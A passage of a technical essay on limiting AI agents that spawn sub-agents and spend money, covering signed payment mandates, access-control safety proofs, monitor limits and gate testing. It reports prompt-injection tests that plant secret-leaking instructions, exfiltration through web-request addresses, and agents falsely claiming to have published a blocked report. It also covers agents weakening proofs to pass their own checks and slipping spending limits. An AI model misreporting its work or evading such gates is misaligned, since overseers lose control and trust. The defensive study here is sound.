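
#### Signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts the limits in a document that the owner signs and other companies check. Google announced the protocol in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of telling an agent to buy two concert tickets for no more than $1,000 as soon as they go on sale.

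If the owner won't be present for the purchase, she signs an "open" mandate containing her conditions. The agent finds something to buy and signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase. A company that holds the owner's payment details checks the closed mandate against the open one before it releases what the seller needs to collect the money. The closed mandate includes a fingerprint of the seller's signed offer, so the agent can't use it for another purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code for these checks. If a seller or the payment company can't determine whether a condition is met, it can return an error and ask the owner to approve the purchase herself.

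AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the available conditions, including a range of amounts, approved payees, dates, repeat purchases and a total budget. One sample mandate allows up to $200 at a single named shop and expires after an hour. For a total budget, the checker adds the new payment to all earlier ones, compares the sum with the maximum, and updates the total after approving the payment. Somebody has to store that running total, because a signature can't supply it. FARIGATE's *What your agent platform must present* lists the AP2 conditions that its gate verifies, which include payees, amounts and dates, but not total budgets.

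AP2 doesn't fully prevent the failures described earlier. Its budget rule doesn't require the checker to compare and update the total in a single step, so an implementation could follow the rule and still approve two simultaneous payments that together exceed the budget. If two payment companies accept the same mandate, each may know only about the spending it handles.

AP2 also relies on the agent not to reuse an open mandate for several purchases. The agent must wait until a seller or payment company has rejected one attempt before making another. Yet AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. It would be safer for the checker to record which mandates an agent has already used. Short expiry times, which AP2 recommends, reduce the opportunity for reuse.

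AP2 also has a smaller problem with units. It defines the limits in an amount range as whole cents, but one of its examples has a maximum of 100.50. Its budget condition gives a currency but doesn't specify whether the number is in dollars or cents. If an owner writes 20,000 to mean $200 and the checker reads it as dollars, her limit becomes $20,000. A fail-closed checker should refuse a mandate whose units are ambiguous.

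AP2's specification does not currently cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. An owner can sign a separate mandate for each child, but AP2 has no standard way for a parent to delegate part of its own mandate to a child. Somebody else must make sure that the mandates total no more than $100.

### Money the owner never lent

A lent budget limits both what the owner can lose and what the agents can do. Money from outside removes the limit on what the agents can do, but not the limit on the owner's loss. If the owner lends *B* and the agents earn *I* into a wallet that the gate doesn't control, they can spend up to *B* + *I*.

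The agent Lobstar Wilde illustrates the difference. Pash put in $50,000, and three days later the wallet held over $300,000, even after the accidental gift, so he had not lost his original money. But the agent was paying strangers $500 each to do tasks it had invented, such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without a phone. A budget based on Pash's $50,000 would have been a poor guide to how many people it could hire.

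Some agents are designed to earn outside income. An Automaton is supposed to live on its earnings and to start children that do the same. Coinbase supplies agents with a "monetize-service" skill for selling services to other agents. Even an agent that covers its own costs should have a budget, because its owner's money isn't the only thing at risk. The agent can use its earnings to start more agents or pay people to do harmful things, and the owner may still be responsible.

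The most direct rule is to send all of the agent's earnings to the owner's account. The agent can then ask for a larger budget, and the gate or the owner decides whether to grant it. This works when customers pay through the owner's checkout, but it doesn't stop the agent from creating another wallet, which requires no permission from a bank, or stop strangers from sending money to a wallet they know about.

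Another option is to limit all spending from a wallet, wherever the money came from. A wallet provider can easily enforce this because it signs every payment. If the limit is $100 a month, an agent that earns $10,000 can still spend only $100. The provider could also move any balance above a set amount to the owner each night, but without a spending limit, the agent might spend some of it first. Both measures work only if the agent has no other wallet.

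The owner could also deny the agent any tool for selling things or creating wallets. This wouldn't hinder the bookshop's price-finder, which doesn't need an income to look up prices. But it would make an Automaton pointless, and an agent with a general-purpose command line could probably write the missing tool itself.

Sellers could help by refusing payments from agents that lack a valid mandate from a person or company. Money in a private wallet would then be much less useful to those agents. But every seller that accepted payments without a mandate would weaken the arrangement and attract the agents that others had turned away.

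Limits on the number of agents should therefore not depend on money. If the stock agent earns $10,000, the owner's limit of two live agents should stay the same. Her gate can enforce that limit for children that run on her own servers, whatever the stock agent can afford, but not for a child on a server that the stock agent has rented with money from another wallet.

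## What can be proved about the rules before any agent runs?

A set of rules can permit a bad outcome even if each rule looks harmless. Suppose one rule lets the bookshop owner's payroll agent start a helper that checks working hours and can read the payroll file. Another rule lets helpers share files with each other. No rule lets the price-finder, which is also a helper, read the payroll file directly, but it can get the file from the helper that checks hours. The owner would like to find this out before she starts the agents.

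### The safety question

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) defines this problem precisely. It describes a system's permissions as a table with a row for every actor and a column for everything an actor can use, including other actors. Each cell contains the actor's rights over that item, such as "read" or "own". The rules are commands that check for certain rights and, if they are present, make a fixed series of changes. These changes can add or delete rights and create or destroy actors or files. For example, one command might let a file's owner give any other actor the right to read it.

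The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that lacked it. Owners often share access on purpose, so Harrison and colleagues advise removing trusted actors from the table first. The bookshop owner would remove herself and then ask whether her agents could spread access to the payroll without her.

No procedure can answer this question correctly for every rule set. Harrison and colleagues proved this by showing that permission rules can imitate any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite list of instructions. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach a given final state. The imitation works as follows:

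1. Each square of the tape becomes an actor, and each actor owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
2. The symbol in a square becomes a right that the actor has over itself. The machine's current state is another such right, and only the actor at the head's position has it.
3. Each instruction becomes a command. "In state *q*, reading X, write Y, move right and enter state *p*" becomes a command that checks one actor for *q* and X, replaces them with Y, and gives *p* to the next actor.
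4. If the head moves past the last actor, a command creates a new one.

At most one command can run at any point, so the table changes exactly as the machine does. The right representing the final state appears if and only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that always answered the safety question could therefore determine whether any such machine reaches its final state, a problem mathematicians had already shown to be unsolvable.

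Creating new actors provides the endless tape. Without the fourth step, the simulation would fail as soon as the machine needed another square. Each new actor only has to store a symbol and sometimes a state. If a family of agents can always add another member, the rules have unlimited memory and can behave in as complicated a way as any program.

It can still be possible to prove that a particular rule set is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to ambiguity in the grammars of programming languages. No procedure can detect ambiguity in every grammar, but language designers can use a type of grammar that they know how to check. The bookshop owner can likewise write her rules in a form that she knows how to check.

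### Rules that can be analysed

If no command creates anything, the table can take only finitely many forms, so a program could in principle check them all. A firm limit on how many actors and files can exist also makes the question decidable, which means some procedure always answers it correctly. The owner's limit of two live agents therefore helps with analysis as well as supervision.

The search can still be enormous. If three agents can each have any of four rights over themselves and each other, the table has 36 yes-or-no entries, which can be filled in almost 69 billion ways. Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem without creation belongs to a class that probably requires exponential time in the worst case.

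They also found a procedure for systems in which each command makes only one change. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* corrected an error in the analysis of this case. The procedure has little practical use because a command that makes one change can create a child but can't also connect it to its parent, as Sandhu (1992) pointed out in *The Typed Access Matrix Model*.

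Sandhu's own solution gives every actor a type that never changes. Creation is acyclic if no chain of types, in which actors of each type can be parents of actors of the next, returns to its starting type. Sandhu proved that the safety question is decidable when creation is acyclic and the rules only add rights.

His method first creates one child of every possible ancestry, a process that ends because no type can be its own descendant. It then applies the remaining rules until the table stops changing. The final table contains every right that the original actors could ever obtain. One child of each ancestry is enough because all children with the same ancestry can obtain the same kinds of rights. Extra rights can't block a later step because no rule requires a right to be absent.

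If managers can create helpers and helpers can create checkers, the creation rules are acyclic. Letting checkers create managers would form a cycle. In an earlier model of Sandhu's, the question is undecidable when arbitrary cycles are allowed. Loops, in which a type creates its own type, are acceptable in that model if the child is no more powerful than its parent. Sandhu writes that this exception carries over to the newer model with minor changes, but doesn't give the details.

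Giving each agent a remaining depth that decreases with each generation removes the loops. The owner can treat "helper with depth 2", "helper with depth 1" and "helper with depth 0" as three types, each able to create only types with a lower depth. The depth rules in DelegateGuard and AgentCap therefore make creation acyclic, even if every agent does the same job.

Sandhu's analysis requires rules that only add rights, but it can still handle systems with revocation if somebody could reverse it. A worst-case analysis can ignore such a revocation because the right might come back. It can't ignore a transfer, in which one actor loses what another gains, or a right that runs out after a fixed number of uses. A lent budget has both features. Sandhu's method could show which agents might ever be able to pay a seller, but not how much they could spend, so budgets need a separate proof. *Safety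 Analysis of the Dynamic-Typed Access Matrix Model* (Soshi, 2000) extends the typed model by letting an object's type change, so that it covers systems that remove rights.

The safety question is undecidable less often than the 1976 result might suggest. Li and Tripunitara's *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* calls it a "myth" that the question is undecidable whenever owners can share access at their discretion. The paper gives an efficient procedure for deciding it in the Graham-Denning scheme, an older set of rules for such sharing.

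| Rules | Always decidable? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any commands, with unlimited creation | No | |
| No creation | Yes | Probably exponential time |
| One change per command | Yes | NP-complete, so probably exponential time |
| Fixed types, acyclic creation, rights only added | Yes | NP-hard, but polynomial time if each command involves at most three parties |
| Graham-Denning | Yes | Cubic time: doubling the input takes about eight times as long |

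For the bookshop, these results suggest giving each agent a permanent type and listing which types may create which. The list should contain no cycles, and the depth limit should be part of the type. Each rule should involve at most three parties, such as a parent, a child and a file. Rules should test that a permission is present ("the grant is active") rather than that something is absent ("the agent is not suspended"), since tests for absence also fail open easily.

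### What a gate can enforce by watching

A gate can base its decision only on the actions so far and the one an agent is now requesting. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program before a violation.

He found that every violation must occur at a definite step, and that nothing the program does later can undo it. Computer scientists call such a policy a "safety property", which differs from safety in Harrison and colleagues' sense. "No helper may receive more than $25" is a safety property because a gate can identify the payment that would break it.

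A gate can't enforce "The child will eventually return the money", because there is never a point at which the promise has definitely been broken. If the price-finder still has the money on Friday, it may return it on Monday or later. Stopping the price-finder wouldn't help, because then it couldn't return the money at all. Schneider gives the example of a seller that has been paid. A monitor can block everything the seller does except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may do nothing.

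A deadline doesn't completely solve the problem. The rule "The child will return the money by 6 p.m." is violated at a definite moment, but a gate can't prevent the violation by stopping the agent, because time still passes. Schneider therefore counts some time limits as safety properties that no monitor of this kind can enforce. Basin et al. (2012) refined his analysis by separating the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passage of time.

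The owner can replace the promise with a limit on actions. She keeps the $20 in her own ledger and bars the price-finder from making payments after 6 p.m. The gate can enforce this by refusing late payments, and the ledger can return the unspent allowance without the price-finder's help.

Secrecy is also outside Schneider's class. Whether a message reveals the payroll depends partly on what the agent would have sent if the payroll had been different, and a gate can't determine that from a single run. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example, which prohibits sending any message after reading a file. That rule would prevent leaks, but it would also stop a price-finder from reporting prices once it had read its list of titles.

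Schneider's analysis also helps explain when failing closed works. Refusing more actions never violates a safety property, so an outage that makes the gate refuse everything can't break rules of this kind. Two gates in a row enforce the rules of both. Refusing can, however, break a duty to act, such as paying the rent on the server that takes orders, and a gate that always refused would be useless to the bookshop.

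### L3M: proofs about the code that runs

A proof about a model of a gate may not apply to the gate's actual code. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that reduces this risk. The system, also called L3M, runs agents that can start other agents and write their own tools. Its developers wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which they can also state theorems about a program and have a computer check the proofs. If a change to the code breaks one of these proofs, the new version won't build.

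The developers assume that prompt injection succeeds and that the model requests whatever an attacker wants. They aim to limit what those requests can do.

#### Tokens that carry a grant

When an agent starts, L3M reads its grant and creates a token for each permission. These tokens are values inside the program, not cryptocurrency. For example, a network token lists the sites the agent may contact, and a file token lists the directories it may change.

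Every function that reaches outside the program needs the matching token as an input. A tool that fetches a web page without a network token won't compile. If the tool has the token, L3M checks the address against the sites the token lists, so an agent allowed to contact only the price database can't contact any other site. The model gets only the tools that its tokens cover.

Only the part of the code that defines a kind of token can create one. A program checks every build and rejects code that creates tokens anywhere else. Eisenach and colleagues proved that, at start-up, L3M creates only tokens that the grant authorizes. They didn't prove that tokens can't be forged; that protection depends on the build check.

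The same restrictions apply to tools that agents write for themselves. Each tool must declare what kinds of access it needs, and it gets only tokens that its author has. If the tool starts a child, the request goes through L3M's usual check. Eisenach and colleagues proved parts of this process, but they support the claim that it fully contains malicious code with informal argument and tests.

#### What the theorems cover

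To start a child, a parent submits the grant it wants the child to have. L3M reads the parent's own grant from its records and refuses the request, rather than trimming it, if the child's grant would be wider. Eisenach and colleagues proved that when a child starts, its grant can't exceed its parent's.

The corresponding theorem for a whole tree is that every descendant's grant fits within the root's recorded grant plus each ancestor's own branches (separate lines of work in the shared store of files) and mail permissions. The root's recorded grant isn't enough by itself, even for the first generation, because a child may use its parent's own branches, which the parent's recorded grant doesn't list. The theorem doesn't rule out a grandparent giving a grandchild something that the parent lacks, and it doesn't cover permissions that a human adds later.

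L3M's budgets are lent budgets. The theorem considers a parent that lends to several children in one batch:

(sum of the children's limits) + (what the parent has left) ≤ (the parent's limit)

If the stock agent has 100 units and lends 30 to one child and 20 to another, it can have at most 50 left. Eisenach and colleagues summarize this as a bound on everything a subtree can spend, but according to their appendix, the proof covers only one batch of loans. Later loans and returns would need another proof. Suppose a child spent 10 of its 20 units and a fault returned all 20 to the parent. The subtree could then spend 10 units too many, and the existing theorem wouldn't rule that out.

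The units are also model calls, not dollars. One call may cost far more than another, and the count leaves out the price of anything an agent buys. An owner who wanted to limit payments would still need a ledger and spending rules. Eisenach and colleagues warn that if she sets no limit on model calls, only the model provider's bill limits the session.

#### When nobody is there to approve

L3M lets an action run without review if the system can undo it or if a token limits its reach in advance. Under the default settings, a second model reviews everything else. If the reviewer objects, the agent can withdraw the request, choose a safer method or defend its choice. If they still disagree after another round, the disagreement goes to a human.

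In an unattended session, L3M refuses the disputed action by default. It also assumes an objection if the reviewer can't be reached or gives no clear verdict. This is fail-closed behaviour, but an operator can change the default answer to yes or turn off reviews. The reviewer can also wrongly approve an action, and then no human sees it.

Creating a child doesn't go through this review. L3M can't undo it, but the parent's grant limits it in advance, so it counts as an action that can run freely. The default refusal therefore wouldn't stop a parent from unwisely creating a child whose grant was within bounds. For spawning, protection has to come mostly from the limits in the root grant.

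In a small test on 37 computer tasks, refusing disputed actions did not measurably lower the success rate. Agents solved 43.2% of the tasks within three attempts when L3M refused disputed actions and 40.5% when it approved them, a difference that could easily be chance. Removing the command line and leaving only tools that need no review had a larger effect, with a success rate of 27.0%, compared with 41.7% for agents that had a command line and no reviews.

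#### What L3M leaves unproved

Each theorem covers a particular check, and none covers a whole L3M session. Eisenach and colleagues argue informally that the checks work together. They trust the Lean compiler, the Linux operating system and the code that finally reads files or contacts websites. They haven't proved that malicious Lean code can't affect the computer while L3M is loading it.

An owner can also grant "wild" access, which includes a command line with no sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a program can reach). The argument that L3M confines its agents doesn't apply in this mode. One command could change the agent's own grant or the ledger, and only the review could prevent this. Even without wild access, an agent that can read a secret and publish a file can publish the secret in that file.

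### Searching the rules for mistakes

A smaller business can analyse its rules without writing its whole system in Lean. If the owner uses a policy language such as Cedar and writes her rules as comparisons joined by "and", "or" and "not", a program called a solver can treat them as a logical formula. It can then check whether the rules would allow any request that they should block. For suitable rules, the solver can either find such a request or prove that none exists, whereas testing covers only the requests that somebody thought of.

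For instance, one rule might permit payments of up to $25. The owner adds another that permits payments to the price database. A request passes if either rule permits it. She uses the solver to look for a request that the new rules permit and the old ones refuse, and it finds a $9,000 payment to the database. She had meant to add an approved recipient, but she also removed the limit on payments to that recipient.

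A solver could also show that no rule lets a helper read the payroll, find a rule that can never apply, or confirm that a simplified rule set permits exactly the same requests. These checks usually cover one request at a time and rely on the records being correct. They can prove that the gate refuses a payment larger than the recorded balance, but not that the balance is right. Checking whether several permitted steps could together give a helper access to the payroll requires an analysis of sequences, like Sandhu's. Schneider notes that existing verification tools can also analyse policies written as automata, which are sets of states with rules for moving between them.

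Other tools analyse an agent's add-ons, often called skills, before anyone runs them. SkillFortify, described in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026), compares what a skill's code can access with what the skill declares. Bhardwaj proves that, within the paper's model of how skills work, a skill that passes this check can't exceed its declared permissions.

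In a test on 270 malicious and 270 benign skills, SkillFortify raised no false alarms but, judging by its reported scores, missed 20 of the malicious ones. Its analysis of how information moves through a skill found no malicious skills that simple pattern matching had missed, so the result isn't strong evidence for that analysis. A skill can also do harm without exceeding the permissions it declares.

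### Is it the right rule?

All these methods start with a rule that somebody wrote. If the owner types $10,000 when she means $100, a proof that her agents can't exceed the root budget is still valid. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in L3M. They prove limits on what a tool call can do, but don't prove that the model should have made it. For example, if a person gives an agent access to private source code and to every website, L3M will enforce that grant even though it lets the agent leak the code.

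A rule can also cover less than its author intended. Schneider points out that "no messages after reading a file" works only if "messages" includes every way of sending information. If the gate counts emails as messages but not web requests, it can enforce the written rule perfectly while an agent sends data out in the address of one.

Letting agents help maintain the gate adds a further risk, because an agent that must keep the proofs valid could weaken a theorem until its new code passes. Eisenach and colleagues therefore recommend that someone else control the theorems and the standards for judging changes.

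Schneider suggests checking a formal rule by working out its consequences, trying it on particular cases or running a prototype. The bookshop owner could ask how large a payment and how long a chain of helpers her rules allow, and which types of agent could ever read the payroll. She can judge those answers without understanding the formulas. A solver can prove that no helper will receive more than $25, but she still has to decide whether a price-finder needs that much.

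## How are gates tested, and what do the results show?

A tester has to send the running gate requests and compare its decisions with the correct ones. Even a proof that no helper can receive more than $25 doesn't establish that the gate reads the amount correctly or refuses requests when the ledger is down. The bookshop's gate on spawning and spending needs five kinds of test.

| Test | Example | What a wrong answer can reveal |
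|---|---|---|
| Requests that must pass | One price-finder with $20, until 6 p.m. | A missing rule, a rule that is too strict, or a gate that refuses everything |
| Requests that must fail | A second helper, or a helper that can read the payroll | A missing condition, or a gate that allows whatever no rule mentions |
| Values at each limit | $24.99, $25.00 and $25.01; the 30th and 31st helper of the month | "Less than" in place of "at most", or dollars read as cents |
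| Simultaneous requests | Two $60 purchases when $100 remains | A balance that the ledger checks in one step and reduces in another |
| Deliberate faults | A dead policy service, a full audit log, a wrong clock | Code that permits the request when something breaks |

Tests of a fail-closed gate should include requests that must pass, because a completely broken gate refuses everything and so gets a perfect score on the requests that must fail. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports a partial failure of this kind. One setup used a language model to judge suspicious tool calls. The judge failed on 12 of the 18 calls that reached it, and the system blocked all 12 because it fails closed. In a replay, the judge reached its output limit on the same 12 calls before giving a verdict. With a limit eight times as large, it gave a verdict on all 18. A tester who counted only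 blocked calls would have recorded 12 successes, so each test should also check the reason for a refusal.

Boundary tests should include zero, missing and negative amounts. *Concordat* (2026) describes a toolkit for building agents, one version of which accepted negative amounts when a parent agent split its budget with a child. A parent with $100 that lent −$20 would have ended up with 100 − (−20) = $120. A test with a negative amount would have caught this bug. The same version also failed to enforce a dollar budget that had run out, which a tester could catch by spending the whole budget and then requesting one more cent.

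To test a limit on the number of child agents, the tester has to count the agents that are running. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes a system that issues a fixed number of task identifiers. If a parent starts too many children, the extra ones get no identifier and the task budget stays intact. But those children have apparently still started, and a test that checked only the budget would miss them.

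A test for overspending on a shared budget has to send requests that overlap in time, because a ledger with this fault works correctly when requests arrive one after another. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects reports of agents that overspent, 11 of which involved a parent sharing one budget among several children without coordinating their spending. When Khan reproduced the pattern, uncoordinated code overspent in all 30 runs. Three safer versions never did, including an ordinary counter with a lock, which makes each child wait while another updates the balance. In a similar test of KedgeFlow's single-use approvals, He and Yu had 32 or 128 callers compete for each of 82 approvals. Across 6,560 attempts, exactly one caller succeeded for each approval.

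### Breaking things on purpose

In fault injection, the tester deliberately disables or corrupts one part of the system, sends a request, and compares the response with one chosen beforehand.

| Fault | Correct response | What a wrong response can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The policy service is dead | Refuse spawns and payments, but still stop agents when the owner asks | An error handler that permits, or a stop route that needs the policy service |
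| The ledger answers too late | Refuse, and ignore the late answer | A caller that gives up on the gate first and goes ahead |
| The audit log is full | Refuse before anything happens | A gate that acts first and writes its record afterwards |
| The gate's clock is an hour slow | Refuse if the clock disagrees with a second source | Expired grants that still work |
| The reply to a payment is lost | Count the money as spent and don't pay again | Double payments, or a refund of money the seller will still collect |
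| The gate crashes while approving | After a restart, treat the approval as either never given or already used | An approval that works twice |

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) calls the policy service a single point of failure, so owners should probably test its failure first. A wrong clock is harder to handle, because a gate can detect that its clock is slow only by comparing the time with something else, such as the timestamp on the latest ledger entry. If that timestamp is later than the gate's current time, either the gate's clock or the ledger's is wrong.

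Some faults cause harm only in combination. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a case in which a payment times out, the budget is refunded, and the original payment then completes late, so the agents can spend the same money twice. A tester who injected only the timeout would see a refund that looked correct and miss the double spending.

In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) tested crashes by ending a process at 16 points while it replaced an agent with its successor. Exactly one agent was active after each crash, the old one in 12 cases and the new one in the other four. He and Yu list five points where a crash would leave KedgeFlow with an unfinished record, but they found these by reading the code and didn't test any crashes.

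### Where to look for the result

A faulty gate can log the wrong result. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) injects this fault, among others, by making a safety check record "pass" for a request that breaks the policy. The agent's own account can also be wrong. In four of Singh and Srinivasa's runs, a gate blocked an agent from publishing a status report, and all four times the agent claimed to have published it.

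The tester needs a separate record of what happened, such as the seller's receipts or a list of running processes. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) uses one to test how software recovers from failed requests to outside suppliers. It runs 50 variations of each of 12 kinds of scenario under four recovery policies, for a total of 2,400 runs. An independent ledger counts the effects, so a double order shows up even if the reply was "ok".

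It also helps to check that the tests catch errors. Zhu and Wang tested their checking program by introducing 28 errors into correct records of their system's decisions and recalculating the checksums so that the records still looked intact. The program caught all 28.

Whoever writes the gate shouldn't see every test. In *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (Castle and Rubeck, 2026), a coding agent repaired a small program until it passed eight known cases. Three repair methods each produced a program that passed all eight, but those programs passed only 14, 16 and 17 of 21 cases the agent hadn't seen. The program wasn't a gate and the experiment used one model, but an owner who asks a coding agent to fix a gate should expect similar failures on cases the agent hasn't seen.

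### Four gates on an airline's bookings

*Reason Less, Verify More* tested whether gates help an agent finish its work. The agent handled simulated customer requests for an airline, using tools that didn't enforce the airline's policy. Without gates, 78% of the agent's failures left the database in the wrong state with no error message.

Four deterministic gates checked each proposed change against the database. They blocked ineligible cancellations, incorrect baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent hadn't read. When a gate blocked a change, the agent received the reason and could try something else.

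The success rate of a small model, gpt-4o-mini, rose from 29.6% (74 of 250 trials) to 42.0% (105 of 250). The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 4.0 to 21.2 percentage points. A repeat with three times as many trials gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, with the estimated share of tasks it would complete five times out of five rising from 8% to 26%. A stronger model, gpt-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the confidence interval for that gain nearly reaches zero and nobody has repeated the experiment.

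The effect on policy violations is less clear. The gates rejected 132 tool calls in the main experiment, but some of those calls were legitimate, and the study doesn't count the violations that got past the gates. An audit pooled the rejections from several runs, with a fifth gate included:

| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 20 |
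| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Basic economy fares | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 |

About one rejection in five was a false denial, and the baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. *Reason Less, Verify More* credits the cancellation gate with almost all of the 12-point improvement in success rate. It was the only one of the five gates whose removal lowered the rate, but the drop was just 2 points, which seems small if the gate produced most of the gain. The better evidence is a task in which a customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, compared with at most 1 in 16 for agents without them.

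These gates fail open, so bugs don't cause refusals. That is a reasonable choice for an experiment about completing bookings, but the results don't show how much a fail-closed version would reduce task success. The designers also tested the gates on the same tasks they wrote them for. In a simulated shop whose tools already enforced the rules, adding gates didn't help, and success went from 40 of 64 trials to 37.

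### KedgeFlow and the rule that was wrong

In He and Yu's twelve boundary tests, a script rather than a model simulates an agent that an attacker already controls. The script sends KedgeFlow requests to take a protected server out of service.

In eight of the tests, KedgeFlow had to refuse a request before anything reached the server, such as when the script presented a forged approval or changed the target after getting a real one. All eight requests failed. Thirty-two simultaneous copies of an approved request produced one action and 31 refusals. When the reply to an approved request got lost, a second attempt didn't repeat the action. Three attempts to reach the server without going through KedgeFlow failed.

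In the remaining test, He and Yu deliberately gave KedgeFlow a policy that was too permissive. The script requested the same harmful action, and the policy allowed it. KedgeFlow then issued a valid approval, checked that the request matched it, and took the server out of service. Every component worked correctly, but exact binding guarantees only that the action taken is the one approved, not that it should have been approved.

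If the bookshop owner typed a limit of $2,500 instead of $25 and her tester worked out the expected answers from the rule set, a $2,000 payment to a helper would count as a request the gate should allow, and the gate would pass the test. To catch the mistake, somebody has to write the expected answers from what the owner wants, without looking at the rules.

KedgeFlow's developers wrote the tests, which ran on one computer against a simulated server. The tests show how KedgeFlow handles twelve situations, but not how often a real agent would get into one, or whether a real company has routes to its servers that bypass KedgeFlow.

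### When nothing goes wrong without the gate

Singh and Srinivasa ran a live model as a coding agent on small software projects, some of which contained planted instructions to leak a fake secret or change a protected file. They compared five setups, running each task twice in each. A "guard" checked where each request was going, and a sandbox cut off the network. A "mediator" outside the sandbox could send requests that the guard had approved.

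| Setup | Attack runs that did harm (small set) | Ordinary runs that succeeded (small set) | Attack runs that did harm (large set) | Ordinary runs that succeeded (large set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
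| The same, with a check for copied secrets | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The top row shows that with no protection, half the attack runs in the small set and two-thirds of those in the large set did no harm. The sandbox's zeros therefore don't mean that it stopped every attack, because some would have failed anyway. In a separate comparison of two security products, one attack never worked even with the protection off, so the absence of harmful runs in two attempts with each product is not evidence that either product stopped it.

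Singh and Srinivasa kept every run, including attacks that failed even without protection, and published the unprotected result beside the protected one. They point out that two runs are too few to tell an attack that never works from one that works occasionally, and that keeping only the successful attacks would bias the comparison.

The sandbox scored those zeros but also blocked every ordinary task that needed to upload something, which was two of eight runs in the small set and 12 of 24 in the large one. The mediator allowed all of these uploads but also sent some of the secrets.

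In a later test, the mediator would send only messages that exactly matched one of four allowed texts. It blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads because the agent had written a backslash and the letter "n" where the rule required a line break. Singh and Srinivasa then changed the rule to accept either form, and both uploads arrived while both attacks still failed. They changed the rule after seeing the failure, and four runs on one message are very little evidence. Still, the case shows why a tester should send each legitimate request in all the forms an agent might use.

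### Two errors, two rates

A gate that refuses everything never makes a wrong permit, and a gate that permits everything never makes a false denial. Either error rate on its own can therefore be zero for a useless gate. A fair report gives both:

- wrong-permit rate = wrong permits ÷ requests the gate should refuse
- false-denial rate = false denials ÷ requests the gate should permit

A single accuracy score doesn't show the difference. If the stock agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are bad, a gate that permits everything is right 99% of the time. Zhu and Wang included two useless gates among their comparisons, one that permits everything and one that refuses everything. Of their 32 cases, 14 were requests to allow and 18 were requests to deny, so the first gate scored 14 and the second scored 18. If most of the cases had been requests to allow, the first gate would have scored higher.

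Khan's tests include a budget too small to pay for even one model call. Unprotected agents overspent it in all 30 runs, while protected agents never did because they refused to start, which Khan rightly reports as a refusal to operate. A milder version of this problem remains with larger budgets because Khan's default settings reserve four to six times what a call costs.

The audit of the airline gates found that the cancellation gate was right every time it refused, but that result doesn't show how many forbidden cancellations the gate let through. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which describes safety checks for robots, reports that its monitors failed to detect 38.7% of violations.

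### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose a tester sends the gate 300 forbidden requests and it refuses all of them. The wrong-permit rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

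For *n* = 300 this gives 0.00994, or about 1%. If the gate wrongly permitted 1% of such requests, a tester would still see 300 clean results about one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 36 | 8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

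The bounds in the rows for 2, 14 and 36 trials are those Singh and Srinivasa give for their own results of zero. Even a 1% rate of wrong permits may be too high for a gate on spawning, since each wrong permit can create an agent that makes further requests.

The calculation assumes independent trials, which are hard to get. Sending a deterministic gate the same request 300 times counts as one trial. Small variations in the request help only if they could change the gate's decision. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* warns that its 50 variations of each scenario are not 50 independent faults.

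A task counts as a trial of the gate only if the agent asks for something forbidden. If an agent works through 300 tasks but makes a forbidden request in only ten, the gate has had ten trials, and the bound is 26%. This is a good reason to send forbidden requests straight to the gate from a script, as He and Yu did, as well as watching live agents.

The bound applies to future requests that resemble the tested ones, but an attacker who adapts won't limit themselves to those. Suppose the gate mishandles one request in 10,000, perhaps because of an unusual currency code. Three hundred random trials would probably miss the flaw, but an attacker who found it could use it in every request, raising the failure rate for their requests to 100%. Singh and Srinivasa's results don't cover this case either, because their attacks were all written in advance and didn't change in response to the defences.

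### Has anyone tested spawning and funding together?

No published study appears to have measured a gate's wrong permits and false denials with live agents that choose both to create and to fund child agents, though several come close.

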